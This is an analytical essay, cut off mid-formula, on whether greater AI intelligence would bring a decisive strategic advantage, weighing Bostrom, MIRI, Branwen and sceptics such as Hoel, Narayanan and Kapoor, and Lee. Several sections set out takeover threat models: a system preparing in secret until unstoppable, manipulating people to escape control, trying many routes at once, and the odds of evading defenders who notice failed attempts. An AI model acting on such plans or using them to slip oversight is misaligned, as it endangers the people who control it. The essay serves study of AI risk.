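# When superior intelligence does not give a decisive strategic advantage

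## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how intelligence could bring one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opponents combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the study of artificial intelligence, where it is now commonly used to express the worry that a machine much more capable than people could take control from them, or hand control to whoever runs it. This worry assumes that greater intelligence would help a machine win against opponents who resist, but sometimes intelligence helps little. A chess grandmaster cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and a brilliant general can run out of ammunition. How much power intelligence brings therefore depends on the contest, so game theory, military thought and computer security are as relevant to this question as AI research.

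### A lead, a fortune and a won battle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead that it held "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The outcome he had in mind was a singleton, which his earlier note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce itself.

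The power needed for a decisive strategic advantage changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require far more than the power to destroy. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lesser level of power that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system that launched its plan too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Showing that AI could not take over the world therefore doesn't show that it could not do great harm.

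Technological leads are common but rarely decisive. Bostrom compared six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union and found that the leader was ahead by between about one month, for putting a person into space, and about sixty months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. None of these leads ended the rivalry. The atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949, is the hardest case to judge. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to achieve one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed, in the Baruch plan of 1946, to give up its monopoly to an international agency, and Stalin refused.

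The advantage may never have existed. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter observed that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. This can't be tested because the war never happened, but the objection rightly concerns how the whole war would have gone rather than how terrible the weapon was.

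In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars and estimated that a thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize everyone else's without serious repercussions. Another participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a clear historical example of decisive advantage, since Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage, carried diseases to which they themselves were immune, and been joined by large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, later answered that an AI would find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war among humans. That is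 a fair reply, but it makes the example depend less on Spanish superiority and more on divisions among the conquered people.

Several authors have tried to make the test more precise. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. That is a severe demand when an opponent has nuclear weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the holder would have to undermine that opponent's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks whether an actor could keep developing its technology while stopping all others from developing anything stronger, and whether it would plausibly be willing to do so. Because willingness counts in this test, a germ that kills 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist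 group but not to a democracy.

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. He listed reasons why human organisations hold back, including risk aversion, moral limits and confusion about what would follow, and argued that an AI might share few of them. Keeping the two separate is more convenient when asking what intelligence can achieve, because a state's refusal to use a weapon doesn't show that the weapon would have failed.

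### From intelligence to a decisive lead

Bostrom's route to such an advantage runs through the speed at which an AI system improves. He wrote the rate of change in intelligence as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (roughly, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. At first human engineers supply most of the effort. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In the simplest case the system supplies all the effort, so that O equals I, and R stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence. This growth is exponential, and very fast if k is small.

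A modest lead can then become an enormous one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and it starts six months before its nearest rival. It finishes in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. In Bostrom's view, those three months would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable its competitors. The example assumes that improvement does not become much harder as the system gets better, and Bostrom acknowledged that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not well known.

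The conclusion is weaker if progress is more gradual. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that advantage is always relative, so rivals who build their own systems along the way could keep rough military parity. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that reaching superintelligence first is not in itself decisive, because AI systems only slightly less intelligent than the leader may be able to resist it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a similar argument, which holds that innovation spreads through trade and theft, rivals are always close behind, and coalitions form against the leader.

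Even a very wide lead in AI has to be turned into a lead in some means of coercing people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) treats superintelligence less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Pimpale lists the forms the result might take, including a strike that disarms an enemy's nuclear forces, drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons, the capture of industry and the manipulation of people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what a US national AI project would have to achieve, and it counts turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other actors as a separate challenge from keeping that lead. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard human extinction as a likely result of the present course, so they have no motive to play down what advanced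 AI could do.

### Intelligence and the things that travel with it

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. When comparing opponents, it helps to define intelligence more narrowly as the ability to choose actions that reach a goal, given the information and options available. To compare two players' intelligence, one would give them the same facts, moves and time, and see who does better.

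Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains, and he describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a very large number of lesser minds working together. In his example, a planet with a million times the Earth's population would have 700,000 living scientists of Newton's rank if one arises for every ten billion people. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only quality superintelligence is a matter of choosing better in the narrow sense, although the other two forms can also improve choices under a deadline, because a player who can examine more options in time will usually pick a better one.

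Digital minds would also have advantages in speed, copying and coordination. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Software can copy itself onto any available hardware. A billion copies of a program could pool their memories every hour, so that each knew what all the others had learned. Copies with a common goal would also avoid many of the quarrels that slow human organisations.

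These advantages are real, but most of them have to be bought. Bostrom estimates that computing power grows roughly in line with funding, at least in the short term, so the number of copies depends largely on money and chips. Information is a separate advantage, since a mediocre card player who can see the other hand will beat a good one who cannot. Material resources such as factories, soldiers and electricity are also separate, even though a clever agent may find ways to acquire them. The distinctions matter because they point to different remedies. If an AI system wins by running ten thousand copies, its opponents can try to run as many of their own or cut off its supply of computers. Extra computers may not help them if the system wins by making better choices with equal resources.

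### Measuring what better play is worth

Game theory gives the cleanest account of what better choices can and cannot win. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. When two players each have a finite number of strategies, such a game has a value v, the result when both play perfectly:

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

In this formula x and y are the two players' strategies, which may include choosing at random, and u(x, y) is the first player's average gain. The first player can secure at least v whatever the opponent does, and the second can hold the first to at most v. In noughts and crosses the value is a draw. Against an opponent who plays perfectly, a player cannot get more than the game value, however intelligent they are.

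Some games favour whoever moves first, so a fair comparison has the players swap roles. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, says that one player outperforms another if it has the higher expected payoff over a series with such swaps, however long the series. In a zero-sum game, nobody can outperform a perfect player. If the game's value to the first player is v, a perfect player can expect at least v in that role and at least −v in the other, for a total of at least zero. A stronger player profits only from the weaker one's mistakes. Wars and political struggles are rarely zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off, and these results apply to them only in part.

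Outside games, the corresponding idea is headroom, the gap between how well people do a task now and the best result anyone could achieve. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish two ways for headroom above human ability to be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses. Or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well, as with forecasting the weather on a given day months ahead, where chaos magnifies tiny measurement errors until the forecast is worthless. They accept that many tasks still have ample headroom. People also do badly at tasks a better mind could master, so poor human performance does not show that a task has little headroom. Even where headroom is large, as it may be in writing sonnets, the task may have little military value.

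The Elo rating, which comes from chess, measures something else, namely how players compare with one another. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. That figure is not the chance of winning. Over a hundred games the stronger player could reach 76 points with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses at all, and for someone who needs only to avoid defeat those are very different prospects. Nor does a rating gap measure how far either player is from perfect play.

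For conflicts between attackers and defenders, the corresponding measure is the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. A poor attacker can defeat a rich defender when attack is cheap compared with defence, as Barnett and Scher believe it is with biological weapons. If defence is the cheaper of the two, an attacker may fail despite being both richer and more skilful.

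Bostrom expected large gains in intelligence to bring large gains in power, based on a comparison between species. He argued that humans dominate the planet because they have a slightly expanded set of cognitive abilities compared with other animals. *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of the same reading group, records that the computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticised this claim. Even if Bostrom is right about the animals, they had no armies, computers or warning. The comparison therefore leaves open whether extra intelligence would keep bringing an advantage in the contests that decide who holds power when opponents have all three.

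## The view that a sufficiently smarter adversary wins

Some of the writers most worried about AI think that extra intelligence keeps bringing an advantage, and that beyond some point the less intelligent side could do nothing to save itself. Bostrom wrote the best-known version of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend a starker version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that even a small edge can be enough.

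### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

*Superintelligence 8* lists the uses of six abilities that Bostrom said would help an AI system take control of the world. Intelligence amplification would let the system make itself smarter, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would win it human support and help it escape control. Hacking would get it computers and money, technology research would get it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. Bostrom calls one of these abilities a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so a program that hacked better than any living person would not qualify on that basis alone.

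Bostrom argues, roughly, that a sufficiently advanced system would have at least one of six superpowers and could use it to acquire the others. He concludes that a system with all six could overcome any opposition and therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage. In his takeover scenario, the system improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it is too strong to stop.

The last step is nearly true by definition, since an agent that outdoes everyone else combined at strategy, hacking and weapons research already has most of what a decisive advantage requires. The step from one superpower to the rest is also fairly plausible. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion thought intelligence amplification was the most important of the six, but pointed out that a system with superhuman social skills could persuade human researchers to improve it, and that a system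 could raise the money to hire them through hacking or business. The difficult part is getting the first superpower. The rest of civilisation includes other people's machines, so a system could beat every individual and every company at all six tasks and still have no superpower in Bostrom's sense. He relied on very rapid self-improvement to get a system to that point.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Every week this nation would do about two hundred years of thinking, and MIRI expects it to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. The paper concedes that experiments take time, and that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It replies that very fast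 thinkers would plan carefully and run few tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that are quick to try out. Most of this nation's advantage is speed and numbers. That makes it no less dangerous, but the example gives little evidence of what better choices could achieve with equal resources.

MIRI also cites AI's track record, claiming that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one person objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things, and a defender of the document conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. Slower progress would give opponents more time to prepare but would not lower the level that AI eventually reaches.

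### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would win. Yudkowsky has long answered that one can know who will win without knowing how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an early essay, he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur cannot guess either player's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city cannot predict the turns but can predict the destination. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he makes the same point about Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If he could predict exactly where it would move, he could play that well himself.

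AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares carry this over to a conflict between humanity and AI. Their argument can be put in four lines:

1. When one side is much better at a contest, an observer can predict that it will win without knowing how.
2. A superintelligence would be much better than humanity at a contest for control of the world.
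3. Its goals would bring it into such a contest.
4. Humanity would therefore lose, and nobody's inability to name the winning moves is a reason to doubt it.

In Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a passenger to the airport, the passenger can predict that they will arrive only by knowing that the friend wants to get them there, plans well enough, and knows the city. Yudkowsky notes that knowing the city is a relation between the driver and the place. The road must also be open. Many recorded chess games show that strong players reliably beat weak ones, but there is no such record for taking over the world against resistance. The claim that a superintelligence would be much better at this contest therefore has to be shown. The comparison with Stockfish illustrates the claim but does not support it.

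Yudkowsky and Soares allow that greater intelligence brings no advantage in some contests. *Book Review*, a long, mostly favourable discussion of their book, quotes their definition of superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering, or at least those "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". Their conclusion therefore depends on a conflict with humanity leaving plenty of such room. MIRI argues that it would, because real life offers far more kinds of move than chess. But extra options can also help the weaker side. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* adds that chess players start with equal forces and a full view of the board, whereas an AI and its human opponents would not.

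Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they mean whatever separates humans from mice, including charisma, and not what separates nerds from jocks. This answers the objection that clever people seldom run countries. But a definition can be too broad. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition makes the more intelligent side the winner almost by stipulation, and leaves open the interesting question of whether a better planner with few resources can beat worse planners with many.

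The argument is still right that failing to think of an attack is poor evidence that no attack exists. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares compares this to people in 1800 trying to work out how to fight a modern army. They could not have listed the army's weapons but would still have lost to them.

### Small advantages that compound

*Complexity no Bar to AI* is mainly a reply to the claim that hard computational problems will keep AI weak, but Branwen also argues there that slight differences in performance often produce large differences in results, so the gap need not be as wide as the one between Stockfish and a human. For example, a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its planning gains a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the business are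 only a few per cent.

The argument is that a smarter agent has at least a slight edge in most decisions, that important outcomes depend on long runs of decisions or on who comes first, and that the edges add up instead of cancelling out. Together, they would make the smarter agent almost certain to win.

Branwen's worked example is a match between the chess program Komodo, which had a rating of 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882. The gap of 476 points gives the program an expected score of about 0.94 per game, which Branwen reads as a 94% chance of winning. In a five-game match the program needs at least three wins, and the chance of getting them is

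P = 10(0.94)³(0.06)² + 5(0.94)⁴(0.06) + (0.94)⁵ ≈ 0.998

The program would lose only about one match in 500.

That reading leaves out draws. A score of 0.94 could also come from winning 88% of games, drawing 12% and losing none. Carlsen would then never win a match, and the program would fail to win only if all five games were draws, about once in 40,000 matches. Here draws make the stronger player even more likely to win the match. But they hurt the stronger player if it has to win every game, as an aggressor might if any surviving opponent could strike back. The chance of winning all five games is 73% with no draws and 53% if 12% of games are drawn.

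Newer programs are further ahead. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, which implies an expected score of about 0.99 against Carlsen at his peak. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal cautions that such estimates are somewhat crude for very large differences in skill. They also apply only to games in which both sides start with all their pieces.

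A lead of 476 points is large, so a small edge would need even more repetition than in this example. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins only 59% of five-game matches, about 84% of 101-game matches, and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Small edges in investing also take a long time to add up. Someone who earns 8% a year has only about 59% more after fifty years than someone who earns 7%, and would need roughly 250 years to become ten times as rich. Branwen observes that an investing edge of 1% a year is worth a billionaire's fortune, which is true for a large enough fund.

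A slight edge therefore needs many rounds to compound, and rounds usually take time. An AI system that makes thousands of trades a day could quickly turn a slight edge into a fortune, but a government that fights one war in a generation could not do the same with a slight edge in generalship. The calculation also assumes the same odds in every round, whereas a real losing side may copy the winner's methods, change the rules or stop playing.

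### Needing only one route to work

Unlike a chess player, a superintelligent adversary could choose the contest. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid a fair fight, making itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. If it were weak in open war, it could turn to persuasion, theft or biology, picking whichever offered the most room to outperform humans and had the weakest defences, so defenders would have to guard all of them. MIRI adds that it could prepare and attempt many approaches at once, and that only one would need to work.

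The arithmetic behind this is simple. If an attacker has n independent routes and each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With twenty routes at 5% each,

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A defender could correctly show that each of the twenty plans would almost certainly fail and still probably lose. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this idea in a fictional scenario about an AI called Sable. According to *Book Review*, they repeatedly have Sable try several tactics and remark that it doesn't matter which one works.

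The 64% figure depends on the routes being independent, and routes often have something in common. Suppose all twenty need the same stolen computers, the attacker has a 50% chance of keeping them, and each route has a 10% chance of success if the attacker does. Each route's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 44%.

Each route is also likely to have several steps. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to go right, succeeds only 35% of the time. Branwen's point about accumulating advantages favours the attacker here, because raising each step to 99% would raise the whole plan's chance of success to 90%. How much intelligence can improve these odds depends on the steps. A better programmer makes fewer mistakes in code, but may be unable to ensure that a hired stranger keeps quiet or that an untried experiment works the first time.

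Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker down. Even if the attacker may try as often as it likes, its overall chance of success is

P = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 20% chance of being noticed and ending the attack, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 21% chance of eventually succeeding. If the chance of being stopped after a failure were only 2%, the attacker would succeed 72% of the time, and if it were zero, an attacker with unlimited tries would be certain to succeed eventually. Noticing failures helps defenders about as much as preventing successes. Starting from the 21% case, halving the chance that each attempt succeeds cuts the attacker's overall chance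 to 11%, and doubling the chance that a failure is noticed cuts it to 12%.

An attacker could avoid this problem by launching everything at once, as MIRI suggests, but it would then have to keep twenty preparations secret. If each had a 5% chance of being discovered before the launch, and one discovery were enough to stop them all, all twenty would stay hidden only 36% of the time. The overall chance of success would be about 23%.

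All these numbers are invented, and the defenders' prospects depend heavily on whether they would act on what they saw. *Book Review* counts the lack of any coordinated response to Sable as one of the scenario's "hard steps", but presumes that plenty of people would suspect something and that this would change little. The book's precedent is leaded petrol, which people kept using for a long time despite clear warning signs. Soares told Bateman that, about ten years earlier, people assured MIRI that nobody would ever let an AI onto the internet, and that companies then connected their systems as soon as they could.

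Those cases are good evidence that people ignore warnings about harm that is slow or has not happened yet. A failed attempt to seize power would be a different kind of warning, and governments often respond much more forcefully to attacks than to forecasts. Soares grants that humanity might recover from some early losses of control, but he claims that at some higher level of ability recovery would be impossible, which amounts to saying that s eventually gets so large that q hardly matters.

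### Humans and other animals

Most of these arguments start from the premises that humans dominate other species because they are smarter and that AI could exceed humans by a similar margin, and conclude that AI would then dominate humans. In the interview with Bateman, Soares says that our ancestors were naked in the savanna and went on to make nuclear weapons. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* claims that humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the two sides were equal in number. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon says that whoever had an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of ants would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

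The comparison does show that modest differences in brains can have enormous consequences, and Branwen uses it to answer people who expect diminishing returns to intelligence. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion, and each step up seems to improve behaviour less than the increase in neurons would lead one to expect. Even so, humans went to the moon and drove many species to extinction. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as people and never became dominant, although Branwen attributes much of that to their body size.

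A more serious objection is that much of the human advantage came from culture and numbers. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were rather scarce. Afterwards, the stock of knowledge grew, and so did the number of people sharing it. No one could make a rifle from raw materials without learning from others, let alone a nuclear weapon. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself credits the human advantage with producing language, technology and complex social organisation, and says that it compounded as each generation built on the last. The outcome of the equal-numbers battle against the chimpanzees likewise depends on what the humans may bring. They would surely win with rifles, but the result is much less clear if they have no tools and no knowledge from earlier generations.

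Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that culture is itself a product of intelligence. Chimpanzees have had just as long to build a civilisation and have not. An AI system could also learn from humanity's written record and copy itself to increase its numbers, so it would not have to start from nothing.

This answer weakens the analogy, however. Chimpanzees could not read human books or use human weapons well. Humans facing an AI would have the libraries and laboratories it had learned from, and could study its methods and adopt some of them. The gap would be like the one between people and chimpanzees only if the AI produced knowledge that humans could not understand or use even after seeing it at work. A superintelligence might do that, but we cannot tell from the history of humans and apes whether it would.

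Another difference, Bateman argued, is that early humans had nobody smarter to watch them, tinker with them or keep a finger on "the big red button". Soares agreed that this gives humanity more of a chance, but not much more, because people can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to escape, and the first real test comes when a failure would be final. This reply assumes a system so capable that one escape is enough, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with apes. The dispute therefore returns to how hard it would be for a system starting with nothing to defeat opponents who already hold the computers, factories and armies.

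## The view that resources, chance and information set the limit

Many critics accept that a machine could become far more intelligent than people but doubt that this would let it overpower them. They regard intelligence as one of several inputs to power, so an agent without money, equipment or facts cannot win by intelligence alone. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the boldest version of this argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on how much power people give to AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee focuses on knowledge that no single system has.

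### Hoel's no-win scenario

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel argues that even if someone built a system a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, it would lose a war against humanity.

He begins with how people judge the value of intelligence. Games such as chess give both sides equal starting forces, so they show how much intelligence helps when everything else is equal, but not how large a disadvantage it could overcome.

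Hoel then changes the starting conditions. He expects to beat the machine easily at chess if it has only its king and pawns, although he is not a practised player. His other example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He thinks a small change in starting resources could make the machine lose to a mediocre player, and that a thirty-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently. Thinking a hundred times faster would not overcome the machine's disadvantage, because the game would run at the same speed for both sides.

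Hoel claims that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small errors grow, useful data becomes scarcer, and numbers and position matter more. His final example is an imaginary game, Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. This is like starting StarCraft with one drone, a basic worker, on a map covered with the opponent's bases. No strategy would consistently win, and an intelligent machine would recognize that.

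Hoel is right in principle that a large enough handicap would defeat any player, but his thirty seconds is a guess, and only actual matches at odds can show how large the handicap has to be. The claim about complexity is less convincing, because noughts and crosses is much simpler than chess and intelligence counts for much less in it. Chance, hidden information and unequal forces can all reduce the value of good play, but a complicated game also gives the better player more ways to improve.

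A reader commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that the conclusion also depends on the word "consistently". A strategy that conquered the world one time in twenty would not be consistent, but it would still be alarming. Hoel asks how a machine that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer the world. The same reader answered that it would not need to predict the weather if its plan worked in any weather.

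A rough formula helps to separate the parts of the dispute. Suppose an agent's strength is

S = q × R

where R is the resources it controls and q is how much it achieves with each unit of them. An agent with a hundred times its opponents' q but a millionth of their resources has only one ten-thousandth of their strength. If it had 1% of their resources, the two sides would be level. Christiano's comparison of a highly productive team with the world's militaries was a calculation of this kind. Real contests are less tidy, because skill cannot always replace a missing resource and a skilful agent may use what it has to get more. A critic can therefore argue either that q has a fairly low ceiling or that R would start small and be hard to increase.

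### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make both arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject placing mice, apes, humans and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, which they consider neither well defined nor measurable. They think what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Like the critics of the comparison with chimpanzees, they attribute human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for merging understanding the world and acting on it into one concept.

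The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps. Greater capability may lead to greater power, which may then lead to loss of control. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that people who fear superintelligence usually see no hope of preventing the first step, so those people try to make sure that a very powerful system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining so much power. Their methods include giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

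Narayanan and Kapoor also think that q has a low ceiling in many areas. Machines far outperform people at chess partly because speed matters so much there, but few real tasks are like that. In other tasks, chance limits performance, and people have nearly reached that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by an earlier test in which AI systems tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

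Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant a biological limit. Better polls and better training can improve forecasts, but people can use those too. They claim that enormous amounts of calculation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, and this can be tested. Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so an AI system that wanted help could still get it by offering wages.

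The pair have since clarified their position more than changed it. In September 2025 they wrote that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so the systems cannot remove them by improving their own design. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes their account at several points, rejecting the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right aims.

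The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds the qualification that attackers can do harm without waiting the years that businesses take to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case about attacks on the offence-defence balance, and they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. Their original essay explicitly left out military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. That is a large omission when the question is whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

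### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), Lee rejects the claim that a single system will master so many cognitive tasks, so quickly, that it can take over the world. He does think it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all such tasks.

If intelligence depended mainly on computing power, Lee says, the stronger claim would be plausible. The smartest system would earn huge profits and use them to buy more chips, which would make it smarter still. The same chips can work on any problem, but knowledge is not interchangeable. Knowing French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so Lee expects them to make or help make the best AI for designing them. He also expects armies and arms manufacturers to keep what they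 know from a rogue machine. He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge it needed was scattered across the economy.

Some of this knowledge is not written down. In a discussion with readers on Understanding AI, Lee noted that workers often cannot put what they know into words, and that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably tell them to stop answering.

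This argument is weaker when companies give a general-purpose system their private documents to make it more useful. Many companies could do this with the same developer's system. Each would still hold its own knowledge, but copies of one program could access much of it. Another reader thought that a mind at the frontier of every field would have many new ideas, because academic disciplines are so isolated from one another.

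Lee also suspected that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it had absorbed what people know. A physics student who has reached the frontier after twenty textbooks will not become superhuman by reading two hundred. But a system can go beyond what people know if it can produce its own evidence. One of Lee's critics cited AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in nine hours by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a proof without observing anything in the world. Lee's argument is stronger for biology, engineering and war, where the evidence has to come from observing the world.

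### What reasoning cannot replace

Probability theory gives an exact reason why. Let H₁ and H₂ be two rival explanations, and D all the data anyone has collected. Then

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The left side is the odds between the explanations after seeing the data, and the last factor is the odds before. If both explanations predict the data equally well, the middle factor is 1 and the data do not change the odds. More thought cannot supply the missing evidence, so someone has to make an observation that the two explanations predict differently.

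Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test that puts AI agents in this position. Each agent receives a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat flows through it, and the results of one heating experiment. It may run four more experiments of its own design before estimating the sample's thermal properties. The simulator may be wrong in ways the agent does not know about. For example, it may leave out a glued joint in the real sample, and running it a million times would not reveal the joint. A clever agent might notice that the real sample heats up differently and use its remaining experiments to find out why, so intelligence helps the agent learn more from each observation.

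The number of observations an AI would need is harder to determine. Lee points to Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb, and to rockets, which may fail because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part. One of his readers replied that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time by relying on simulations and existing data, not by watching prototypes collapse. Bostrom told Lee in an interview that a smarter designer could choose structures that would work despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement.

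Lee sees a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that nobody, however clever, could predict the specific results of evolution, yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". Lee argues in his review for Understanding AI that living things may be too complex for anyone to understand fully. The two statements about evolution and DNA are compatible, because a designer can stick to cases it can predict. Skyscraper engineers can do this by drawing on a long record of earlier buildings and tests of steel, but no such record would exist for a wholly new kind of weapon.

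The effect on speed is easy to calculate. If people would spend A years thinking and B years testing, an AI that thinks s times as fast and needs only a fraction m of the tests takes

T = A/s + mB

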